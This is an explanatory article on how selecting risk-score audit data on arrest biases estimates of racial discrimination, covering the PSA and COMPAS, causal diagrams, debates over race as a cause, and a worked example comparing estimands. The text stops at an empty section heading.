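# Auditing risk scores with arrest data: how selection on arrest biases estimates of unequal treatment

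## Arrest records, risk scores and the causal terms an audit needs

In much of the United States, judges receive a risk score when deciding whether to release an arrested person. A risk score is a number or category that predicts an outcome, usually a new arrest or a missed court date, from facts such as age and past convictions. An audit is a study of whether such a score, or a decision system built around one, treats groups differently. The best-known audit, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, examined COMPAS, a commercial score used in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica found that, among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk.

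Everyone in that comparison had already been arrested. The same is true of most audits of this kind, because courts keep files on defendants, but nobody keeps matching files on the people police could have arrested and didn't. If race affects who gets arrested, the racial groups in the data may differ in other ways before anyone is scored. Working out how that affects an audit requires some terms from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, and a clear understanding of the order of events.

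### From the street to a second arrest

Suppose an officer in Dane County, Wisconsin, sees a man standing outside a shop at night. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) call such a sighting an encounter and make it their unit of analysis. If the officer drives on, the encounter goes unrecorded. Police record an encounter only if contact goes far enough to trigger a reporting requirement, so an analyst has no data on the people officers saw and ignored, and doesn't know how many there were.

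An officer who stops a man may let him go, write him a citation or arrest him. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) place this choice early in a common sequence of decisions that continues through pretrial release, charging, verdict and sentence. Court data begin later in this sequence than police data. Dane County uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is meant only for adults whom police have arrested and booked into jail and who will come before a judge for a release decision while their case is pending, according to the Arizona Judicial Branch's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022). A man who receives a citation and goes home has no PSA, nor does a seventeen-year-old whom prosecutors charge as an adult or someone who has only broken a rule of probation.

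If the jail books the man, he next has a first appearance hearing, where a judge decides whether to release him until the case ends and on what terms. The judge may have the PSA, and also has a police officer's sworn account of the incident. A defence lawyer sometimes adds information about the man's job, family and years in the county. Imai and colleagues lacked access to this additional information, so the judge's decision is hard to explain from the recorded data alone.

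They analysed 1,891 first hearings. In about three quarters of them the judge asked for a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, and in the rest the judge asked for cash. From their counts, 29% of the people with signature bonds had a new crime recorded, compared with 14% of those whose cash bond was set above $1,000. Someone who can't raise the money stays in jail, with little opportunity for a new arrest, so the lower rate doesn't show that the second group was safer. Outcomes that are missing because of an earlier decision are called selective labels.

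The Broward data give some idea of how many people an audit loses after arrest. ProPublica obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. It kept 11,757 after discarding assessments from probation, parole and other later stages, and 7,214 of the people in the data had the two years of follow-up needed to calculate error rates. An auditor can count these losses, but there is no count of the people lost before arrest.

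### Two scores

The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created the PSA in 2013. Its researchers started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions. They could use about half, because in the others the defendant had stayed in detention or the data were incomplete, according to the *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that supports the tool's users. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide, and many counties elsewhere have adopted it too.

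Staff fill in the PSA's nine factors from administrative records, without an interview, and a fixed public table of points converts them into three scores. The scores for missing court and for a new arrest run from 1 to 6, and the third is a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the factors used in each score. The table has eleven rows because two of the nine factors also have a combined version.

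| Factor | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | | ✓ | |
| Current violent offence | | | ✓ |
| Current violent offence and aged 20 or younger | | | ✓ |
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | | ✓ | |
| Prior felony conviction | | ✓ | |
| Prior conviction of either kind | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Prior violent conviction | | ✓ | ✓ |
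| Missed pretrial hearing in the past two years | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Missed pretrial hearing, older than two years | ✓ | | |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | ✓ | |

The list doesn't include race, gender or the number of prior arrests. An earlier arrest can still raise the score without a conviction. An unresolved charge counts as pending, and under the Arizona manual a missed hearing counts even if the court later dismissed the case.

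COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. It is a family of scales for use at different stages, from pretrial release to parole. Each of its main risk scales gives a score from 1 to 10, usually grouped as low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10).

Sources disagree about how much goes into a COMPAS score. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* described a set of scores derived from 137 questions, none of them about race. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items measure needs, such as treatment. Part of the gap may come from how inputs are counted, because one input can be a whole scale. The violent recidivism formula printed in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice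 Risk Scoring* has five terms: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of non-compliance, and a term for work and education. The history terms each cover several questions.

COMPAS uses arrests more directly than the PSA does. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists a "criminal involvement" scale among the components of general recidivism risk. The first item on that scale is the number of times police have arrested the person, as an adult or a juvenile, whether or not the arrests led to convictions.

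COMPAS also has a separate pretrial scale, the PRRS-II, whose structure is simple enough to write down:

raw score = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈

Here the x's are eight facts about the defendant, the w's are weights and a is a constant. One of the eight is the number of arrests or new charges while on pretrial release. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS-II Factsheet* (2019) reports that Northpointe built the scale from data on 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, all of whom had been released at some point. The scale predicts a missed court date or a new felony arrest. The items are public, but only licensed users and stakeholders can get the weights.

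### Potential outcomes and causal diagrams

We define a score's effect on a decision by comparing the same case with and without the score. Let Z be 1 if the judge sees the PSA and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 if the judge demands cash and 0 if the judge accepts a signature. In our man's case, D(1) is the decision the judge would make with the PSA, and D(0) is the decision the judge would make without it. These are called potential outcomes. The effect in his case is D(1) − D(0), which nobody can observe because the judge makes only one of the two decisions.

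Researchers can estimate the average of D(1) − D(0) over many cases. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues had court staff give the judge the PSA printout when the case number ended in an even digit and withhold it when the digit was odd. The digit has nothing to do with the defendant, so the two sets of cases should be alike on average, and the difference in the judge's decisions between them estimates that average. The difference was tiny. Based on their counts, the judge required cash bonds in 25.6% of cases with the PSA and 25.2% of cases without it.

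Race has no case number. Knox and colleagues define its effect by imagining a civilian of another race in the same encounter, with the place, the hour and the behaviour unchanged. Nobody assigns that at random, so the analyst has to reason about what else differs between encounters. A causal diagram helps by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. The main line for our man is:

officer's perception of race → arrest → score → bail decision → rearrest

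The diagram also needs other arrows. Perceived race may affect the bail decision directly, if judges treat black and white defendants differently. The strength of the evidence affects the arrest, and it also affects the bail decision through the officer's sworn account. Each arrow included or left out is an assumption about the world.

A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. For example, the place of an encounter affects the race of the people an officer is likely to meet, and it may also affect how readily officers make arrests. If it does, an analyst who ignores place will attribute some of its effect to race. Comparing encounters in the same place removes this error.

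Arrest needs different handling because it comes after perceived race. It is a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. If an officer arrests a black man for something he would have overlooked in a white man, the black man faces a bail decision because of his race, however fair the judge is. Other men would have been arrested whatever their race. Statisticians call such groups principal strata, defined here by whether a person would be arrested if perceived as black and if perceived as white. Arrest records don't show which group a person belongs to.

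Arrest is also a collider, meaning a variable with two or more causes. Here, two of its causes are perceived race and the strength of the evidence. Suppose these are unrelated among civilians on the street, but officers arrest white civilians only on strong evidence and black civilians on strong or weak evidence. Race and evidence are then related among those arrested, because the evidence is strong against every white defendant but weak against some black defendants.

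### Adjusting for something the treatment has changed

The usual reference for this problem is Rosenbaum's *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* (1984). It warns that adjusting for a concomitant variable that the treatment has affected, which later writers call a post-treatment variable, can bias the estimate of the treatment's effect. But Rosenbaum did not rule out such adjustment in observational studies. In a passage that the blog state0610 (2015) reproduces, he wrote that adjusting and not adjusting can each give biased estimates, "but for quite different reasons". He thought adjustment might be advisable where the post-treatment variable plausibly stands in for something relevant that nobody measured beforehand, as when test scores from the second year of high school stand in for scores before entry. He also allowed it where the groups differ a lot on a post-treatment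 variable that the treatment was not expected to change much. In both cases he wanted the analyst to examine how the conclusion changes under a range of plausible assumptions about the treatment's effect on that variable.

An auditor who controls for prior arrests as a stand-in for past conduct relies on the first of these exceptions. This is reasonable if race has little effect on arrest, but much less reasonable if the effect is large.

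The auditor can't avoid conditioning on the arrest that opens the case, because the file holds only people who were arrested. This causes two separate problems. The first is that arrest is a mediator, so comparing only arrested people removes any effect race had through the arrest. A study of how race affects a person's treatment at every stage from the street to jail can't do without that effect. Its loss may not matter for a study of judges alone, because such a study isn't about what officers did.

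The collider problem is more serious because it also affects studies of judges. In the earlier jail example, white defendants have the stronger cases against them. A judge who sets bail purely on the evidence will therefore be harsher on white defendants on average and look biased against them, while a judge who adds a penalty for black defendants may look neutral. Knox and colleagues describe this pattern in police use of force, where the white civilians in the records tend to pose a greater threat than the minority civilians. Ignoring that difference can hide bias against minorities or even make police look biased against whites.

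This spurious association arises only if race affects arrest and some other cause of arrest, missing from the file, also affects bail. If the court accurately recorded the strength of the evidence, an analyst could compare defendants with equally strong cases, and the false pattern in this example would disappear. Defenders and critics of arrest data disagree about whether real files contain enough information to do this.

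Randomising the treatment doesn't prevent selection bias if the selection happens afterwards. Coppock (2019) gives the example of an experiment in which researchers emailed election officials under different names. Officials answered 70.5% of the emails with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those with Latino names. That comparison is sound, but the researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. This meant looking only at officials who had replied, and the name had already affected who replied.

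### After which treatment?

Whether a variable is post-treatment depends on which treatment is being studied. If the treatment is the officer's perception of race, the arrest, the score, the bail decision and any rearrest all come after it. In the Dane County trial, the treatment was the PSA printout, which came after the arrest and can't have changed who was arrested. Restricting the trial to arrested people therefore doesn't bias the effect it was designed to estimate. The score is also pre-treatment in that trial, because staff calculated it in every case and varied only whether the judge saw it.

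In the trial, Imai and colleagues found that the PSA printout had little effect on racial differences in judges' decisions. Random assignment supports that finding, at least for people like those in the county's jail. It does not establish how much of the existing racial difference is due to race itself, because arrest is post-treatment for that question.

Rearrest comes after both treatments. Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility*, point out that a person in the trial became eligible for a second PSA only through a second arrest. That arrest could depend on the judge's first decision, which could depend on the first PSA. For this reason, earlier analyses of the trial kept only each person's first case. The tool can affect only the second arrest, though the two arrests may look identical in a court database.

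### Three roles for an arrest

Suppose the man goes home on a signature bond and police arrest him again a month later for a new offence. In his first case, the new arrest is an outcome, a "new criminal arrest" that an auditor will use to judge whether his first score was right. The new arrest also starts a second case, because once the jail books him he enters the data again with a new PSA. His first arrest is now an input to that PSA. Its charge is still open, so it counts as pending, the only item used in all three PSA scores.

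Under the Arizona manual, a citation or summons is enough to count as a new criminal arrest, though a person needs a jail booking to get a PSA. Some older PSA documents call the outcome "new criminal activity", an even less precise name, since a crime that leads to no arrest or citation doesn't count.

Unequal policing can enter through any of the three. Alison Shames, co-director of APPR, defended the PSA in Wisconsin Law Journal's *Supporters, opponents argue racial preconceptions skew pretrial assessments* (2020) by citing validation studies in which it "predicts equally well for people across race and ethnicity". Two of the PSA's three scores predict arrest. If officers arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a score can predict those arrests equally well in both groups and still overstate how much more crime the black defendants will commit.

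## What it means to change a defendant's race in an audit

Anyone who reports an effect of race on a charge or a bail decision compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been of another race. Researchers disagree about how to imagine that second case, and some doubt that it makes sense at all.

An officer arrests a man and writes an incident report, and a prosecutor decides from the report alone whether to charge him. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, imagine taking such reports and randomly setting the stated race to "white" or "Black", with everything else unchanged. The effect of race is then the difference in charging rates between the two versions. They mention two similar experiments that researchers have run, a field trial that hid the suspect's race in police narratives prosecutors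 used for real charging decisions and a survey that asked prosecutors about hypothetical cases in which the race varied.

### No causation without manipulation

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that race can't be a cause. He held that a cause has to be something an experimenter could in principle give to some people and withhold from others, like a drug, and no experimenter can change a person's race. On this view, the question of what would have happened to a black defendant if he were white has no answer. The question of what would have happened to a patient without a drug does have one, although we can't observe it. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), Holland repeated the argument in 2003 but also recommended careful study of how race interacts with things that people can manipulate.

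The council uses Dr. Seuss's Sneetches, whose social rank depends on having a star on their belly, to illustrate the problem. A machine can add or remove the star, so an observer can compare how others treat the same Sneetch with and without it. The council points out that such a machine would also end the hierarchy, because everyone at the bottom would use it. For racial inequality to last, people must be unable to change their race this easily, which also makes race hard to study as a cause.

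Other scholars reject Holland's rule and accept imaginary changes that nobody could carry out. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, repeat an analogy with smoking. Researchers can't make people smoke, but they can learn its effects by comparing smokers with similar non-smokers. This only partly answers Holland, because it is clear what it would mean for a particular man not to smoke, but much less clear what would be different about him if he were of another race.

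Under Holland's rule, researchers can run the report experiment, because they can easily change a word, but they can't call the result the effect of the man's race.

### Perceived race, and the moment of perception

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceptions of race instead of race itself, because a prosecutor's belief about a man's race can change even if his race can't. They argued that this also helps with post-treatment bias, because a perception happens at a particular time. In *Timing Is Everything*, a blog post about the same research, Greiner suggests that the treatment begins when the decision maker under study first perceives the trait. Anything that happened earlier can't be an effect of that perception.

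An officer and a prosecutor each perceive the man's race, at different times, so there are two treatments. Gaebler and colleagues write D for race as the officer perceives it and Z for race as the prosecutor perceives it. Each can be b (black) or w (white). M is 1 if the officer makes an arrest and 0 otherwise, with potential values M(b) and M(w). The charging decision is Y(z, m), which depends on the prosecutor's perception and on whether there was an arrest. Nobody can charge a man without an arrest in this model, so Y(b, 0) = Y(w, 0) = 0. The order of events is:

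D (officer's perception) → M (arrest) → incident report → Z (prosecutor's perception) → Y (charge)

The arrest and the report come after D but before Z, so they are post-treatment in a study of the officer and pre-treatment in a study of the prosecutor. The report experiment changes only Z, so an arrest that the officer made because of the man's race stays in both versions of the report. Equal charging rates would then be evidence about the prosecutor, but not about whether the officer acted fairly.

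In real files D and Z rarely differ, because the prosecutor usually learns the man's race from the officer's report. Without an experiment, an analyst has to compare reports about different men. This comparison requires subset ignorability, the assumption that among arrested people with the same recorded details, perceived race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under each perception.

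Gaebler and colleagues suggest that the two-treatment model may also fit a single decider. For example, an officer might stop a motorist after glimpsing his skin tone and then see a name on his licence that suggests another race. This case is harder because, by Greiner's timing rule, the officer's treatment began with the glimpse, so the stop is post-treatment by the time the officer decides whether to search the car. The model is most convincing when the second decider has had no earlier contact with the person.

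### Changing the whole person or one feature

Knox and colleagues imagine replacing the civilian in an encounter with someone of another race. They count the new person's skin tone, dialect and clothing as part of the treatment, so they don't have to imagine someone identical except for race. They hold the circumstances of the encounter fixed, so their effect of race excludes the influence of earlier decisions, such as sending more officers to communities of colour.

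Substitution doesn't depend on what the officer perceives. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026) uses a version in which race is the social category a civilian already has when he crosses paths with the officer, even if it is too dark for the officer to see him. The reason is practical, since New York police record a civilian's race on a form after a stop, and an analyst who defined race by that entry couldn't study whom officers choose to stop. The paper treats the entry as an imperfect proxy for the earlier category.

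The report experiment can't reproduce this substitution, because the researcher changes a word on the prosecutor's copy only after the encounter is over and the report is written. A different man outside the same shop might speak differently to the officer, who might then write a different report or none.

Knox and colleagues take the phrase "bundle of sticks" from *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016). Sen and Wasow prefer to separate the bundle into its elements. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (Wasow, 2015) quotes a list of possible elements: skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status. Researchers can then show a decision-maker a racial cue, as the report experiment does, or compare people within one racial group who differ in a single element. For example, an auditor could use only reports about black men and vary the neighbourhood.

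In *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, the political scientist Pepinsky (2014) liked this solution but suspected that it answers a different question. He thought researchers who use it manipulate the conditions under which people understand race, not race itself or its elements. That is a fair description of the report experiment, where the defendant himself stays the same. The distinction matters little if the question is how the prosecutor responds to a racial label, but it matters a good deal if the question is how being black affects a man's chances in court.

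### When the second decider is software

For a table of points, which perceives nothing, the counterpart to Z is the set of values entered into it. Race isn't one of the PSA's nine factors, so changing "white" to "Black" in the police report doesn't change any defendant's score. An auditor can verify this by reading the scoring table. An officer's perception of race may still have raised the score by contributing to an earlier arrest whose charge is pending.

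A language model that reads the whole report receives the stated race as input, along with any name, street or quoted speech. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that a ticked box, a written description and the sight of a person may each give a human decision-maker different ideas about race. Similarly, a test that changes a race field doesn't show how a model responds to a name in the text, so audits need to specify which inputs they change.

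### Can everything else stay the same?

So far, the disagreement has been about which change to imagine. In a more radical criticism, Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the whole attempt to detect discrimination by changing race and keeping the rest fixed. Her objection would remain even if someone invented a machine like the one in Dr. Seuss. Mossé and colleagues, who go on to answer the argument, set it out roughly as follows:

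1. Direct racial discrimination against a person occurs only if her race causes others to treat her worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if an intervention can change it separately from the model's other variables. This requirement is called modularity.
3. Race is a social construction, partly made up of things like names, schooling and neighbourhood, so nobody can change it separately from them.
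4. Causal models therefore can't represent racial discrimination.

The third premise is the contentious one. On a "thin" view, race consists of appearance and ancestry, to which society attaches great importance, and a defendant's neighbourhood is a separate fact. On a "thick" view, race includes social position, of which neighbourhood is a part. Changing a defendant's race while holding neighbourhood fixed would then be contradictory, and auditors who control for neighbourhood would be removing part of what they are studying.

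Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend this argument to perceived race. They first distinguish being exposed to race from perceiving it. A prosecutor is exposed to race when he reads the word "Black", but he perceives race only when he forms racial beliefs about the defendant. Researchers who want to study perception need to specify those beliefs, because otherwise they can't tell which facts are part of the treatment and which are confounders.

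Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that in a society with a racial hierarchy, these beliefs extend well beyond skin and ancestry. They cite studies in which names typical of black Americans led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. In other research, people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was black.

Such beliefs then affect how the prosecutor reads the rest of the report, so identical details can create different impressions of the two defendants. Suppose both versions list no prior arrests. A prosecutor who thinks black men face a higher risk of arrest will find the clean record surprising for a black defendant and ordinary for a white one. If both versions place the arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn, the white defendant will surprise the prosecutor more.

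The usual way to write the effect, with X standing for everything else in the report, is:

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

Here D is the prosecutor's perception, which Gaebler and colleagues call Z. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this treats x as the same thing for black and white defendants. They replace x with bx and wx, the record as it appears when it belongs to a black or a white defendant. They also reject the idea that race and the record are separate causes that interact, just as people don't read a word by reading its first letter and then adding the effect of the others.

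Hu and Kohler-Hausmann finally argue that if no two defendants of different races can be alike in every way, someone has to make a moral decision about which similarities entitle them to equal treatment. Suppose prosecutors charge white arrestees more often than black arrestees with the same number of prior arrests. The standard reading is that the prosecutors discriminate against white people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this doesn't follow if prosecutors may properly consider that discriminatory policing has lengthened black arrestees' records. Kohler-Hausmann had already argued that calling an act discriminatory both describes and judges it, so a causal estimate alone can't settle whether the act is discriminatory.

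The report experiment still works as a study of exposure despite much of this criticism. If the word the prosecutor reads is assigned at random, then the word causes any systematic difference in charging, including one that arises because a clean record seems more impressive in a black defendant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can study exposure, but they distinguish this from studying perception. Their criticism is strongest against using the result to decide whether a prosecutor discriminates. A prosecutor who is harsh on everyone arrested in Brownsville would not respond to the changed word, though most of the people he treats harshly might be black.

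They also accuse Gaebler and colleagues of wrongly separating discrimination in charging from the accumulated effects of earlier discrimination, since those effects shape what prosecutors believe about black defendants. This criticism seems only partly fair. The two-treatment model sets aside how this particular man came to be arrested, but it doesn't set aside the prosecutor's beliefs about black men in general, and changing his stated race would change whether the prosecutor applies those beliefs to him.

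The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) raises the same objection to fairness methods in machine learning. It criticizes a test that the computer scientist Judea Pearl quotes in his book *Causality* from a 1996 American court decision. The test is whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different "and everything else had been the same". The part of the objection about interpretation is weak for a score like the PSA, because a pending charge adds the same points for everyone. The part about what race consists of still applies, because if exposure to policing is partly what it means to be black in America, a score can respond to race without using it as an input.

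### Replies to the critique

One response is to deny that names and neighbourhoods are part of race. Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* belongs to a line of work in which they are signals of race that a researcher can vary separately. Mossé and colleagues object that this works only if everything on the critics' list is a signal, including social status, which returns us to the thin view of race as little more than appearance and ancestry. They also think that Greiner and Rubin's move to perceptions only postpones the problem, since perceiving a man's race and perceiving his name may be just as hard to separate.

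They reply that race and its components belong in two different causal models. They illustrate this with a bird trained to peck at anything red. A detailed model has the shades crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while a simpler one has only red and blue. A mapping between the models, called an alignment, assigns crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The alignment is causally consistent if changing the shade and then translating the result into the simpler model gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the colour. Red and crimson never appear in the same model, so nobody has to change one without the other. In the same way, race can appear in a simple model and names, schooling and neighbourhood in a detailed one, and modularity has to hold only within each model.

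In the report experiment, changing the stated race would be one of several ways to change race in the simpler model. The result is informative about race as a whole only if the other changes have similar effects. Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, in which the average effect of the components is very close to almost all of their separate effects. They accept that this might fail. On a job application, for instance, replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically black university, may have a different effect from replacing Greg with Jamal. Suppose changing the stated race moved the charging rate by one percentage point and changing the neighbourhood moved it by ten. No single number could then be called the effect of race, and an auditor who changed only the stated race couldn't discover this.

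The reply therefore defends causal models in principle, but they must still pass a demanding empirical test. It also leaves the moral question open, as Mossé and colleagues acknowledge. An altered document may describe few real people or none. Tolbert's *Causal Agnosticism About Race* goes further and recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for causal inference often don't hold for race. Mossé and colleagues answer that an unusual comparison can still be relevant if there is a good argument that the two people deserve the same treatment.

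Leavitt and colleagues take no side on which comparison is right. They argue that choosing a contrast and estimating it are separate tasks, and illustrate this with two imaginary experiments on police patrolling stairwells. In the first, a coin flip determines whether each officer goes to a building on New York's wealthy Upper East Side, where he meets a white civilian, or to one in Brownsville, where he meets a minority civilian. Neighbourhood therefore changes along with race, as the critics would want. In the second, the officer's building, and so the neighbourhood, is fixed, and the coin flip determines only whether he meets a white or a minority civilian.

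For charging decisions, let v be everything in the report except race, and let y(1, v) and y(0, v) be the prosecutor's decisions for a black and a white defendant. The two contrasts are:

same report: y(1, v) − y(0, v)

typical reports: Σ y(1, v) p₁(v) − Σ y(0, v) p₀(v)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of black and white defendants with each kind of report. Suppose a prosecutor charges 60% of people arrested in one neighbourhood and 40% of people arrested elsewhere, whatever their race. The first contrast is then zero, but if 70% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants come from the first neighbourhood, the overall charging rates are 54% and 44%, so the second contrast is ten percentage points. Whether this gap is discrimination depends on whether the prosecutor has a good reason to treat the neighbourhoods differently.

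As Leavitt and colleagues point out, selection is a problem under either definition of race. In both stairwell experiments, an officer's use of force enters the data only if he makes a stop, and officers may stop minority civilians more readily. However, an analyst has to choose the contrast before choosing control variables, because estimating the first contrast requires holding neighbourhood constant, while estimating the second requires letting it vary.

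## The different effects an audit can measure

Even after an analyst has decided what it means to change a person's race, "the effect of race on a risk score" can refer to several quantities. They differ in which people they cover and in whether race is allowed to affect the arrest as well as the score. The quantity a study is meant to measure is its estimand, and two studies of the same county can estimate effects with opposite signs because their estimands differ. Knox and colleagues complain that research on policing often leaves the estimand undefined, so readers can't judge whether the method suits it.

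### An invented county

Suppose officers in a county have 1,000 encounters with black civilians and 1,000 with white civilians. In each group, 100 encounters involve a serious offence, 100 involve a minor offence and 800 involve no offence. Officers arrest everyone they see committing a serious offence, but they make arrests for minor offences only when the person is black.

A tool then reads each arrest file, including the person's race, and flags some people as high risk. It flags 70% of serious cases and 30% of minor ones when the file describes a black person, and 60% and 20% when it describes a white person. A language model could behave like this, though the PSA couldn't.

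| | Black civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrests for serious offences | 100 | 100 |
| Arrests for minor offences | 100 | 0 |
| Flags in serious cases | 70 | 60 |
| Flags in minor cases | 30 | 0 |
| Flags as a share of arrests | 50% | 60% |

The two groups behave identically, and both the officers and the tool treat black people worse. An auditor working from court files knows about only 300 of the 2,000 encounters.

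The notation is the same as in the previous section, with the tool replacing the prosecutor. D is still the officer's perception of race and M the arrest, but Y is now 1 if the tool flags the person. Y(b, 1) is therefore the tool's result for an arrested person whose file lists them as black. E[…] means an average, and a vertical bar inside it means "among".

### Effects among arrested people

The naive comparison is the difference between the two percentages in the last row of the table:

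naive comparison = E[Y | D = b, M = 1] − E[Y | D = w, M = 1] = 50% − 60% = −10 points

The difference of −10 between the groups' averages makes the tool look lenient towards black people, although it is harsher on them in both serious and minor cases. The black group's average is lower because half of its cases are minor. The −10 correctly describes the files, but it isn't an effect of race because the formula doesn't compare what would happen to the same person under two races.

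To measure how the tool responds to race, an auditor could take all 300 files and run each one twice, once with "black" and once with "white". The average difference is the direct effect among the arrested:

direct effect = E[Y(b, 1) − Y(w, 1) | M = 1]

The effect is 70 − 60 = 10 points in serious cases and 30 − 20 = 10 points in minor ones, so the average is +10 points. Gaebler and colleagues call this quantity SATE_M, short for second-stage sample average treatment effect. Knox and colleagues write the same formula and call it CDE_M=1, the controlled direct effect, but they find it hard to interpret. In their research, the same officer stops a civilian and then decides whether to use force, so they have to imagine the officer being made to stop a white civilian he would rather have left alone. Auditing the tool doesn't require this, because the arrest has already happened and only the file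 changes.

A different effect results from going back to the encounter and changing race there, for the same 300 people:

ATE_M=1 = E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w)) | M = 1]

An audit can measure the average total effect of race among the arrested. For the 200 people arrested for serious offences, race makes no difference to the arrest, so its effect on the flag is still +10 points. The other 100 are black people arrested for minor offences. If they had been white, officers would have let them go and the tool would not have scored them, so the effect is 30 − 0 = +30 points. The average is (200 × 10 + 100 × 30) / 300 = +16.7 points.

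An analyst can also calculate this effect for arrested black people only, which gives ATT_M=1. (The extra T stands for "treated", the statistical term for people who received the treatment, which here means being black.)

ATT_M=1 = E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w)) | D = b, M = 1]

The effect is +10 points for half of these 200 people and +30 points for the other half, so the average is +20 points. This estimand is useful for counting harm. Since 20% of 200 is 40, 40 of the 100 flags on black people wouldn't exist if the officers and the tool had treated everyone as white.

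All three figures are correct, but only the +10 measures the effect of the tool alone. Reporting +16.7 or +20 as the tool's bias would blame the tool for arrests that officers made.

### Effects across all encounters

The total effect includes everyone an officer saw, whether or not there was an arrest:

total effect = E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w))]

Among the 2,000 encounters, 200 have an effect of +10 points, 200 have an effect of +30 and the other 1,600 have none, so the average effect is +4 points. Because the two groups behave identically, comparing their flag rates, 100 and 60 per 1,000 encounters, gives the same answer.

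The people officers let go matter here, even though nobody gets a flag without an arrest. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, warn against ignoring them. In the county, officers let 100 white people go after a minor offence. If these people had been black, officers would have arrested them and the tool would have flagged 30 of them. These 100 people account for 1.5 of the four points.

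Zhao and colleagues also split the total effect into a part that goes through the arrest and a part that doesn't:

total effect = E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(b, M(w))] + E[Y(b, M(w)) − Y(w, M(w))]

The first term keeps "black" in the file and changes only how the officer perceives the person. This removes the arrests for minor offences and 30 flags per 1,000 encounters, or three points. The second term keeps the arrests that officers would make of white people and changes the file, which accounts for one point. The share of the effect attributed to the police depends on the order of these changes. It is three quarters in this order, but half if the file changes first, because each change then accounts for two points. The tool's extra flags in minor cases require both a biased arrest and a biased tool, so that one point could be attributed to either.

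The causal risk ratio uses the same two averages as the total effect but divides them:

causal risk ratio = E[Y(b, M(b))] / E[Y(w, M(w))] = 10% / 6% = 1.67

A ratio of 1 would mean that race made no difference to the average risk. Zhao and colleagues proposed this estimand for policing research, where it has a practical advantage. If officers in the county had seen 8,000 innocent people in each group instead of 800, the total effect would fall from 4 points to about 0.5 although nobody's treatment had changed, but the ratio would still be 1.67. Researchers can also estimate the ratio without knowing how many encounters there were, though they still need to know the racial mix of those encounters.

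The drawback of a ratio is that it doesn't show how large the risks are. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a risk of police violence of 0.01% for black residents and 0.001% for white residents, a difference of only 0.009 percentage points but a ratio of ten. Both the difference and the ratio seem worth reporting.

Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024), in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, prefer the risk ratio to the direct effect because the ratio includes discrimination in both the decision to stop someone and the later use of force. They worry that the direct effect alone may understate discrimination. Including both decisions makes sense in a study of policing, but it makes the ratio a poor test of a tool. Suppose the county bought a new tool that ignored race and flagged 60% of serious cases and 20% of minor ones. It would produce 80 flags on black people and 60 on white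 people, so the risk ratio would be 1.33 even though the direct effect was zero.

| Quantity | Whom it covers | Where race changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive comparison | 300 arrested people | Nowhere | −10 points |
| Direct effect among the arrested | 300 arrested people | In the file | +10 points |
| ATE_M=1 | 300 arrested people | At the encounter and in the file | +16.7 points |
| ATT_M=1 | 200 arrested black people | At the encounter and in the file | +20 points |
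| Total effect | All 2,000 encounters | At the encounter and in the file | +4 points |
| Causal risk ratio | All 2,000 encounters | At the encounter and in the file | 1.67 |

### Effects with the wrong sign

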